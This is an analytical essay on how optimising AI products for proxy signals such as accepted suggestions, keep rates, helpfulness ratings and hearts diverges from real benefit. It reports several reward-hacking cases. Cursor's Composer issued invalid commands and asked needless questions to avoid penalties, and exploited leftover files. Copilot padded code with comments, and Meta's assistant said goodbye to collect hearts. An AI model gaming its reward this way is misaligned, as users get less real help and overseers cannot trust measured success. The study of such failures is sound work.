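*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which true value must rise and then fall as best-of-N draws more drafts. If, across all possible replies, true value increases with proxy score among the lowest-scoring replies but decreases among the very highest-scoring ones, then according to the paper's theorem it has a single peak as n grows. Beyond that peak, which the authors call the hacking threshold, every additional draft lowers true value. If true value increases with proxy score at both ends, more drafts always help.

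With enough drafts, the winner almost always comes from the extreme top of the ranking, so if value is falling there, it must eventually fall for the user too. Khalaf and colleagues' claim of a single peak is too broad, because they allow any bounded pattern of value in between. Suppose that replies between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the score are worth 1, as are those in the top 0.1%, and all others are worth 0. The average value is then 0.15 with one draft, 0.50 with 10, 0.10 with 100 and 0.63 with 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds if value climbs to one peak and then declines as the score increases, as in the worked example.

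Khalaf and colleagues also offer HedgeTune, a method for finding the peak. The developer collects a sample of replies and gives each one a proxy score and a score from a better but more expensive measure, such as a stronger AI judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. When an assistant picks the best of n drafts, a reply at percentile u has a weight of n·u^(n−1), so the highest percentiles count for more as n grows. The average true value for any n is therefore a weighted average over the sample, and HedgeTune solves for the n at which this average stops rising. In the worked example, that would be about 10 drafts. The method can also tune a softer kind of selection, which picks a draft at random but favours those with higher scores.

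In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. Even when this affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection delivered about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N, starting from around 50 drafts. In a second test, they trained small reward models on another model's preferences and used 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was not to select at all if the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout.

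In the second test, the "true" reward was again a reward model's score. To protect users with HedgeTune, a company would need to measure how much a sample of replies benefited them, and the method would work only as well as that measure. HedgeTune needs this measurement only once per calibration, so a slow or expensive one, such as a follow-up survey, might be practical.

### From a model to a product

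None of these results shows where a real product lies on its curve. In the worked example, the position of the peak depends heavily on the penalty assigned to tone. Halving the penalty, so that value is q − b²/4, moves the peak from about 10 drafts to about 300. At a tenth of the original penalty, value would start to fall only after more drafts than any company could produce. Nobody knows the penalty for a real assistant, and it surely varies between users and situations. For example, a compliment that comforts a nervous student may mislead someone who is about to invest their savings.

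The models also simplify what the company does. Reinforcement learning can build on rare kinds of reply from one round to the next, which best-of-N cannot do, and the usual penalties or caps on optimisation may stop the process well before or after the peak. The models assume that users don't change, but real users may learn to discount daily praise or come to expect it. Either would change what a heart means while the company is still optimising for it.

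## Code assistants trained on accepted suggestions

Code completion tools are unusual in getting a reaction to every suggestion they show. As a programmer types, the tool shows a suggestion in grey text at the cursor, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing, which counts as a rejection. By contrast, the programmers in the Google study rated fewer than one chat turn in a hundred.

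### Evidence that acceptance was a good proxy

In early 2022, GitHub investigated whether accepted suggestions reflect a benefit to programmers. For *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot, the company's code completion tool, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements about their productivity, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score.

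They then compared this score with acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that a programmer accepts, and with more demanding measures, such as the share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after periods of between 30 seconds and 10 minutes. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the score, at 0.24, and every persistence measure did worse. This surprised the researchers, since a suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes has wasted their time. They propose that a flawed suggestion can be a useful starting point. A rough draft of a difficult function may help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes, but a persistence measure counts the draft as a failure once the programmer reworks it.

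A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the score. It also comes from people using the same model, since GitHub did not change it during the study. Programmers who accepted more suggestions felt more productive. A company that optimises the acceptance rate assumes that a new model with a higher rate would make the same programmers more productive, which doesn't follow from that result.

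Developers can also misjudge how AI affects their productivity. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% more productive when it had made them about 20% less productive.

Acceptance also varies with the programmer and the time of week. Copilot's American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and found that a developer's past acceptance rate was among the best predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion.

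### When a suggestion saves time

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a suggestion is worth showing if the aim is to save programmers time. Checking a suggestion takes time V, and waiting for it to appear may take time L. With probability p the programmer accepts it and spends time E editing it. Otherwise the programmer writes the code by hand, which takes time W. If a rejected suggestion does not change how long the writing takes, then on average:

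time with the suggestion = V + L + pE + (1 − p)W

time without it = W

time saved = p(W − E) − (V + L)

The suggestion is worth showing only if p is above a threshold:

p* = (V + L) / (W − E)

The chance of acceptance above which a suggestion saves time varies by suggestion. Suppose a short suggestion takes 2 seconds to check, needs no editing and replaces 3 seconds of typing. It saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 67%. A draft function that takes 12 seconds to check, and replaces 120 seconds of writing with 40 seconds of editing, saves time if that chance is above 15%. If programmers accept the short suggestion 60% of the time and the draft 20% of the time, the short one wastes an average of 0.2 seconds each time it is shown and the draft saves 4 seconds. A tool that ranked the two by acceptance rate would choose the short one, even though it wastes time.

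Mozannar and colleagues could not apply this formula directly because the times were too hard to predict. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. They instead estimated only p, using two weeks of records from 535 Microsoft programmers who had seen about 168,000 Copilot suggestions, and proposed hiding suggestions that programmers would probably reject.

At one setting, this filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had in fact rejected 91.3% of those. The acceptance rate without the filter was 22.5%, so out of 1,000 suggestions programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that they accepted, which leaves 179 acceptances out of 471 suggestions. The acceptance rate rises to 38%, even though programmers accept a fifth fewer suggestions. (The paper gives the new rate as 45.6% and calls this a likely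 overestimate. Its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing when it appears. In a separate study, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing around each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve states. A model using only the tool's own records predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time for programmers whose data it had not trained on. Adding the labels raised this to 83.6%. The programmers applied the labels afterwards, so their decisions to accept or reject may have influenced some labels. Even so, the size of the increase suggests that many rejections have more to do with timing than with the code. A tool that trains on those rejections will learn to avoid some good suggestions.

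### Why acceptance favours fragments

A company can also use predicted acceptance as the score for best-of-N selection among candidate suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour incomplete code. If each line of a seven-line block has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the others, the whole block is right only 48% of the time, compared with 90% for the first line alone.

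Researchers cut off the known solutions to 164 Python exercises at every possible point, from the first word fragment to the complete code. A model trained on the Copilot records then scored each piece by how likely a programmer was to accept it. All the pieces were correct as far as they went, so the complete solution would have been the most useful. When the prompt already included some of the solution, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in over 60 exercises, and in at least 40 it was a single word fragment. When the prompt contained only the description of the exercise, the lengths of the highest-scoring pieces were spread almost evenly.

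The scoring model may have exaggerated the effect. It learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, and Copilot may already have favoured short ones. No programmer saw the fragments, so the experiment did not measure how often people would have accepted them.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then began optimising other measures too, including accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that programmers accept and keep. A later model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

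### From short suggestions to needless comments

A measure that counts retained characters favours longer suggestions, even if programmers keep the same fraction of every suggestion. An early Copilot model trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores. GitHub calls this reward hacking and says it responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It does not identify which part of the reward was responsible, but counting retained characters would have done little to prevent the problem, because a comment cannot break a program and programmers therefore have little reason to delete one.

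Microsoft's coding teams later had a similar problem, which they describe in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). They wanted a model that could propose related edits in several places at once, so they tried a bonus for responses with more than one edit. Some models began to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments, and the team dropped the bonus. Nine models trained with the bonus made a median of 1.41 edits per response, compared with 1.33 for nine trained without it, but an AI judge approved fewer of their suggestions (a median of 30.7% against 34.4%). The two groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

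One of the same team's A/B tests shows why it helps to track both acceptance and retention. Users of a new model accepted about as many suggestions as users of the old system (2.9% more, well within the margin of error), but the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds was 13.3% lower. This measure does not show whether programmers accepted shorter suggestions or deleted more of what they accepted. The version Microsoft released also changed how the editor presents suggestions, and had no significant fall in retained characters.

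The way suggestions are presented can change how many users accept, even when the model stays the same. In another test, the team switched off a feature that reveals a suggestion gradually as it arrives. Users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, but the amount of code they kept did not change significantly. Anyone who judged the tool by acceptances would have mistaken the effect of this feature for a considerable improvement in the model.

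### Cursor Tab's threshold

The code editor Cursor has taken training on acceptances furthest. (SpaceX now calls the product Grok Build, according to Smith (2026), *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.) Its completion model, Cursor Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that Cursor releases a version of the model, collects users' reactions and trains the next version on them. The release and data collection take 1.5 to 2 hours.

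This method trains on real reactions to the current version, so it needs no reward model. This largely avoids the prediction gap, but the benefit gap remains.

The post illustrates the method with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

average reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

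Showing the suggestion earns a higher average reward than showing nothing only if p is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. The same holds for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, so the designers can make the model more or less selective by changing t.

The formula from Mozannar and colleagues, by contrast, gives each suggestion its own threshold. A fixed 25% threshold would show the short suggestion from the earlier example, which wastes programmers' time, and hide the draft function, which they accept 20% of the time and which saves them 4 seconds on average.

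The simple reward also favours splitting code into smaller suggestions. Offering the seven-line block all at once earns an average of 0.48 − 0.25 = 0.23. Offering it line by line earns an average of 0.65 for each line shown, or about 3.4 in total if the programmer stops at the first wrong line. That is roughly 15 times as much for the same code. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward they actually use also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the possibility of showing more suggestions afterwards. Those adjustments could remove this incentive, depending on their details.

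The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions. The main change was that they rejected fewer, as the table shows for an assumed starting accept rate of 30%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accept rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
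| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

If the accepted suggestions are as useful as before, this is an improvement, because programmers get the same help with 30% fewer unwanted interruptions. But if the new model offers fewer ambitious suggestions and more easy ones, programmers could accept just as many and get less out of them. The published figures don't cover the length of the accepted suggestions or how long they stayed in the code. Some of the suggestions that are no longer shown may also have been useful even though users would have rejected them, for instance by reminding a programmer that a function exists.

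Tests at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, suggest that this concern is realistic. De Moor and colleagues added a filter that hides suggestions users would probably reject. The acceptance rate rose by 33–48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completion fell by 10–14%, though the falls were not statistically significant because each test had fewer than 300 users. A larger test, with about 3,500 users, tried a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completion fell by 2.4%, both significant changes. The results show that acceptance rate and the share of code a tool contributes can move in opposite directions, although a lower share is not necessarily worse for the programmer.

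### Composer and the penalty for trying

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code, so a single press of Tab no longer shows whether the user accepts its work. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that Cursor uses instead. The first is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model checks the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, but probably didn't if the user pastes in an error report.

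Cursor also trains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking from this training.

Composer issues commands to read files or use the terminal. The team initially discarded any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer then began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so received no negative reward on those tasks. Training of this kind makes failed attempts less likely but does not discourage invalid commands, so invalid commands gradually replace real attempts on difficult tasks. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

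In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

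In both cases Composer could avoid a penalty by not making a real attempt. Cursor Tab's reward is designed to allow this, since showing no suggestion earns 0 and a rejected suggestion earns −0.25. That makes sense for completion, where a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but someone who has given an agent a task still needs it done.

Jackson and colleagues also report an A/B test of a version of Composer trained on users' reactions. Edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error for these fairly small changes.

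The persistence figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many edits the agent made. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Overall, users keep 80%. If the agent stops making risky edits, the figure rises to 90%, but users lose eight edits they would have kept. The drop in messages expressing dissatisfaction is more encouraging, because users who wanted an edit and got a question would probably complain. The drop would be weaker evidence if the same kind of message had supplied the training reward.

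### Whether real users expose reward hacking

According to Jackson and colleagues, training on real use increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will not tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Real use also avoids some weaknesses of simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and try tricks to earn more reward.

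The two Composer cases only partly support the argument. Users received broken commands and unnecessary questions, but the reward did not penalise either, so users' frustration alone could not correct the training. The team discovered the drop in editing by monitoring a metric whose decline the reward did not penalise.

Monitoring can also catch hacks in simulations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in simulation that began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. The team noticed such behaviour during training and occasionally added rewards to counter it.

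For the next version, Cursor created exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a codebase. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that in one exercise the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's definition. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor's automated monitoring tools helped find these workarounds without any user having to complain.

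Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is correct, but that condition is the point in dispute. Users will soon notice an agent that refuses to edit, but they are less likely to notice a subtle bug or that working code will be difficult to maintain. Code with either problem can stay in place for months, and a persistence measure will count it as a success.

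The Composer team expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The gain in clarity depends on how carefully users check the result, and longer tasks usually leave them with more code to check.

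## Bland text from rewards for broad approval

Optimising for acceptance can shorten code suggestions, because each extra line gives the programmer another reason to reject the suggestion. Similarly, almost any specific claim in ordinary text will put somebody off, especially if the readers disagree with each other, so a reward for avoiding objections favours text that is vague, familiar and inoffensive.

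Suppose five residents rate two statements about their town's High Street from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The specific statement is "Close the street to cars on Saturdays and fund this with a £2 parking charge." The vague one is "The High Street should be pleasant to visit and easy to reach."

| Resident | Objection to the specific statement | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
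| Parent | None | 7 | 5 |
| Cyclist | None | 7 | 5 |
| Café owner | None | 7 | 5 |
| Furniture seller | Customers need their cars | 3 | 5 |
| Commuter | The parking charge | 3 | 5 |
| **Average** | | 5.4 | 5 |
| **Number who agree (5 or more)** | | 3 | 5 |

The specific statement has the higher average approval. But if the reward counts how many people agree, or depends on the least satisfied person, the vague statement scores higher, although it gives the council nothing to act on.

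Vagueness is rewarded only if raters tolerate it. If the residents had given the vague statement a 3 because it lacked substance, it would not have won on any of these measures.

### How Community Notes scores a note

X, formerly Twitter, uses broad approval to decide which corrections its users see. In its Community Notes programme, contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rating model behind this, which counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0:

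predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The overall mean μ reflects how readily contributors call notes helpful, and the rater intercept i_u is higher for lenient raters. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. The system estimates all these values from the ratings alone, without asking about anyone's politics.

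For example, suppose every rater has a viewpoint of −1 or +1 and a baseline (μ + i_u) of 0.3. Of the 20 people who rate one note, the 18 at −1 call it helpful and the 2 at +1 call it unhelpful. A note viewpoint of −0.5 and an intercept of 0.2 fit these ratings exactly. Another note gets helpful ratings from 70% of each side and unhelpful ones from the rest, so its viewpoint is 0 and its intercept is 0.4. The first note has a larger share of helpful ratings, 90% against 70%, but half the intercept. X's threshold for showing a note is an intercept of 0.40, with some further conditions.

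The real calculation also penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors. It therefore attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can and holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. To pass, a note's ratings must average 0.47 above what the raters' habits and viewpoints predict if it has 50 ratings, or 0.76 above if it has 10.

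These rules make it hard for a merely inoffensive note to pass, and only about 9% of all notes ever do. With a baseline of 0.3, a note that everyone rated somewhat helpful (0.5) would score at most 0.2. Laprevotte shows that a weakly supportive rating can even push a note back below the threshold when it has just passed.

Survey evidence also suggests that the notes X selects have some content. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw only the tweet. In an earlier survey the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of raters. The 41% figure may be too high, because the team used that survey to choose the algorithm. At the time, though, the algorithm was only choosing among notes written by people who had not been trained on its scores.

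### Training writers on the ratings

A model trained on those scores would face much stronger optimisation pressure. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written partly by members of the Community Notes team, proposes such training. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft, and the system would calculate the note intercept from those predictions and use it as the reward.

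Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise this score would quickly find "a safe, bland optimum". They expect notes to converge on a single inoffensive style, which could also crowd out more expressive human writers. They suggest an extra reward for notes that are stylistically novel or that explore a different framing or line of research, with human notes as examples. But a novelty score would also be a proxy, and a model might raise it by repeating the same content in unusual phrasing.

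X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026.

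The Community Writer puts much of the 2025 proposal into practice. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, was further trained on what people previously found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each model and keeps the one that a classifier rates most likely to seem helpful and free of opinion. Further filters reject drafts that resemble past failures, and another model deletes submitted notes whose early ratings look poor. Miller and colleagues compare writers on approval, speed and the number of ratings they use up, none of which measures whether the notes are becoming more alike.

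According to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the think tank R Street, 18.0% of AI writers' notes reached helpful status between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the human rate. Among notes that completed the review process, R Street gives success rates of 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. But either blander or better writing could produce these rates.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their AI writer submitted over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13% against 18%). Li and Bakker attribute this partly to X's rules, which made AI writers wait until enough users had flagged a post. When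 they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

Raters can also add tags to explain their ratings. The table shows the average share of eligible ratings with each tag, for posts that had both kinds of note.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
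| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes seemed more neutral, but raters did not say they left out more. They were also longer, averaging 36 words against 27, and cited more links, so the neutral style doesn't seem to reflect a lack of content. Many of the "not needed" tags went to AI notes that corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. Training on ratings cannot explain the neutral tone, because Li and Bakker used a general-purpose model with instructions to follow the Community Notes guidelines and a filter against opinionated phrasing.

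Revising notes to meet objections has worked less well. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then rewrites in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.8% of these reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Scores generally improved over successive revisions, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among those linked to clear gains, so blandness is not the obvious explanation. Collaborative notes also attracted a median of only 5 raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and the scoring heavily penalises notes with few raters.

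A writer can avoid objections by choosing easy subjects as well as by writing cautiously. X sets each AI writer's daily quota by its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day and a 20% hit rate allows 500, so a writer gains by skipping posts on which raters are likely to split. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a helpful note. In the largest feed, it discards 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those on which a human note later succeeded. Some of the discarded posts may have had too few viewers to attract enough ratings. AI writers have also extended coverage, since 42% of posts with a helpful note have only AI notes.

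### Consensus statements

Other systems write statements for groups of people who disagree. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes one built at the AI company DeepMind. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, given that person's opinion, and the system chose the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement.

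In more than 70% of comparisons, groups preferred these statements to those of models that had only instructions or a few examples. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although the people who wrote those opinions weren't trying to find a consensus. About half of the questions divided the group, and on 40.8% of those, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

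Statements may lose substance in gaining this kind of agreement. In one example from the paper, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted them only in places such as built-up areas, and the third was mostly content with the current ones. In its statement, the system described the current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near pedestrians and more education about fast driving. Two of the three people had asked for some lower limits, but the system replaced these with measures that few people would oppose.

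Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system was writing statements that would please anyone by silently leaving some participants' opinions out of its input. Those participants agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. This is good evidence that the statements reflected the particular group's opinions and were not just platitudes. They could still have been vague about the point in dispute, since a statement can mention everyone's concerns without settling anything.

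The choice between averaging and protecting the least satisfied person decides the High Street example, but it made no reliable difference in these experiments, perhaps because the 16 candidates rarely included such a stark trade-off.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, chooses a statement by voting instead. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 16 statements, a second model predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system does this four times, and the members themselves then rank the four winners to decide the final statement. Tessler and colleagues found that groups using the system moved towards a common position.

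Participants also often preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators for their clarity, informativeness and apparent impartiality, according to Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. This counts against the charge of vagueness, because people are unlikely to find an empty statement informative. However, readers' judgements don't measure how much the statements committed anyone to.

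Chooi and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that the voting rule lets a slim majority override a minority. They propose giving each group veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 40% of the members could block a statement if they all preferred more than 60% of the possible alternatives to it. In the High Street example, the furniture seller and the commuter make up 40% of the group, so they could block the specific plan if more than 60% of the alternatives were vague statements that they both preferred. Protecting minorities could therefore produce blander statements, depending on which alternatives the language model tends to write.

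The most direct evidence that people use vagueness to win agreement comes from a study in which Ravi and colleagues asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a bonus for winning the most support. After each revision, a language model predicted how much 90 interviewees would support the policy. Some students could also listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only the predicted support. One student who saw only the predictions described adding words to "mask the meaning" of a statement. Another, who could hear the reasons, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

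Predicted support rose from around 50% to between 70% and 75% in both groups. Their statements were about equally specific, averaging 1.68 and 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, but there was no comparison group that wrote without trying to raise a score. The remarks therefore show that some writers discovered the tactic, but they don't show how much it changed the statements overall. These writers were people, so the training of language models cannot explain why they tried it.

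### Other causes of bland text

Language models can be bland without any reward for approval. An early example is Smart Reply, which Google launched in 2015 to suggest short answers to emails. In a blog post that year, Google researcher Greg Corrado wrote that the prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in reply to almost anything. Google had trained it to predict likely replies, and a few stock phrases are likely after many emails.

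The remedy was to account for how common a reply is in general. Suppose "Sounds good" has an 8% chance of following a particular email and a 6% chance of following any email, while "Tuesday at three works" has chances of 2% and 0.1%. The first reply is more likely, but the second is 20 times as likely as usual, which suggests it fits this email better.

Modern language models also begin by learning to predict text, and their answers can be very similar. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) summarises research by Jiang and colleagues on an "Artificial Hivemind" effect. They found that models repeated themselves when given the same creative task several times, and that different models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, gave similar answers.

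Training on human preferences can make this worse. Khan and Wester cite Zhang and colleagues, who attribute part of the sameness to typicality bias, the tendency of human evaluators to favour familiar text over unusual text. A simple model shows how training can amplify such a bias. Let the reward for an answer be its quality plus w times the logarithm of its starting probability, so that w measures the raters' taste for the familiar. If c is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best achievable policy is:

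final probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + w/c) × e^(quality/c)

If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, training without typicality bias leaves these unchanged. If w is five times c, the exponent is 6, and the more familiar answer's probability rises from 60% to 92%. One rater with a mild taste for the familiar is enough to cause this, even without any disagreement between raters.

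People sometimes prefer unusual answers to typical ones, though. Khan and Wester built a tool that samples a model's usual answers to a prompt and then steers new ones away from them, which increased the variety of meaning among the answers by 85–167%. Sixteen people who regularly use AI for creative work rated the unusual answers higher on average for usefulness and coherence. The group was small, and people who do creative work may value novelty more than most raters do.

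Safety training may also make text blander by teaching a model to hedge on sensitive subjects. A developer's instructions can have the same effect, and probably did for Li and Bakker's note writer. To isolate the effect of rewarding broad approval, an experiment would have to train copies of the same model on different rewards and compare how specific and varied their texts were.

Bakker and colleagues ran a partial test by comparing the same fine-tuned model with and without the final selection step. Selection raised agreement and quality ratings, but neither rating measures specificity.

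X may already have the data for a better test. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer can submit notes from both CN Grok and its other writing model, Grok 4.20, which relies on detailed instructions. Comparing these pairs would show whether the model with extra training on Community Notes data writes vaguer or more uniform notes. The comparison would not fully isolate the effect of that training, because the models' instructions also differ and both notes have to pass the same filters.

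## Chat assistants trained on hearts and thumbs-up

When a company trains a chat assistant on hearts or thumbs-up, only the user who receives a reply rates it. Warmth and agreement can then easily win approval, because nobody with a different opinion rates the reply. A Community Notes writer, by contrast, has to satisfy raters who usually disagree with each other.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

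Han and colleagues considered three reactions that users of Meta's assistant could leave: hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They chose hearts partly because these best predicted whether new users would stay. A rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like the assistant may both leave hearts and come back, so training it to collect more hearts would not necessarily bring anyone back.

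The reward model learned from a million replies, of which 100,000 had hearts. It scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

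They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also learned from a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both based on annotators' judgements. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
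| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is about 1% to 19%, which may be too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

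Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, which correspond to differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points. The percentages depend on where the scale has its zero, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry reward model because only differences between scores affect its predictions. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, an annotator choosing between a baseline reply and an aggressive-version reply, each with its version's average score, would prefer the baseline's about 56% of the time. The average loss is smaller than a 16% fall sounds, though losses on some kinds of question could be much larger.

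### Why the assistant said goodbye

Because users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, messages containing "bye" in the training data were about twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the assistant learned to exploit it. In one example, a user says hello, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye each time.

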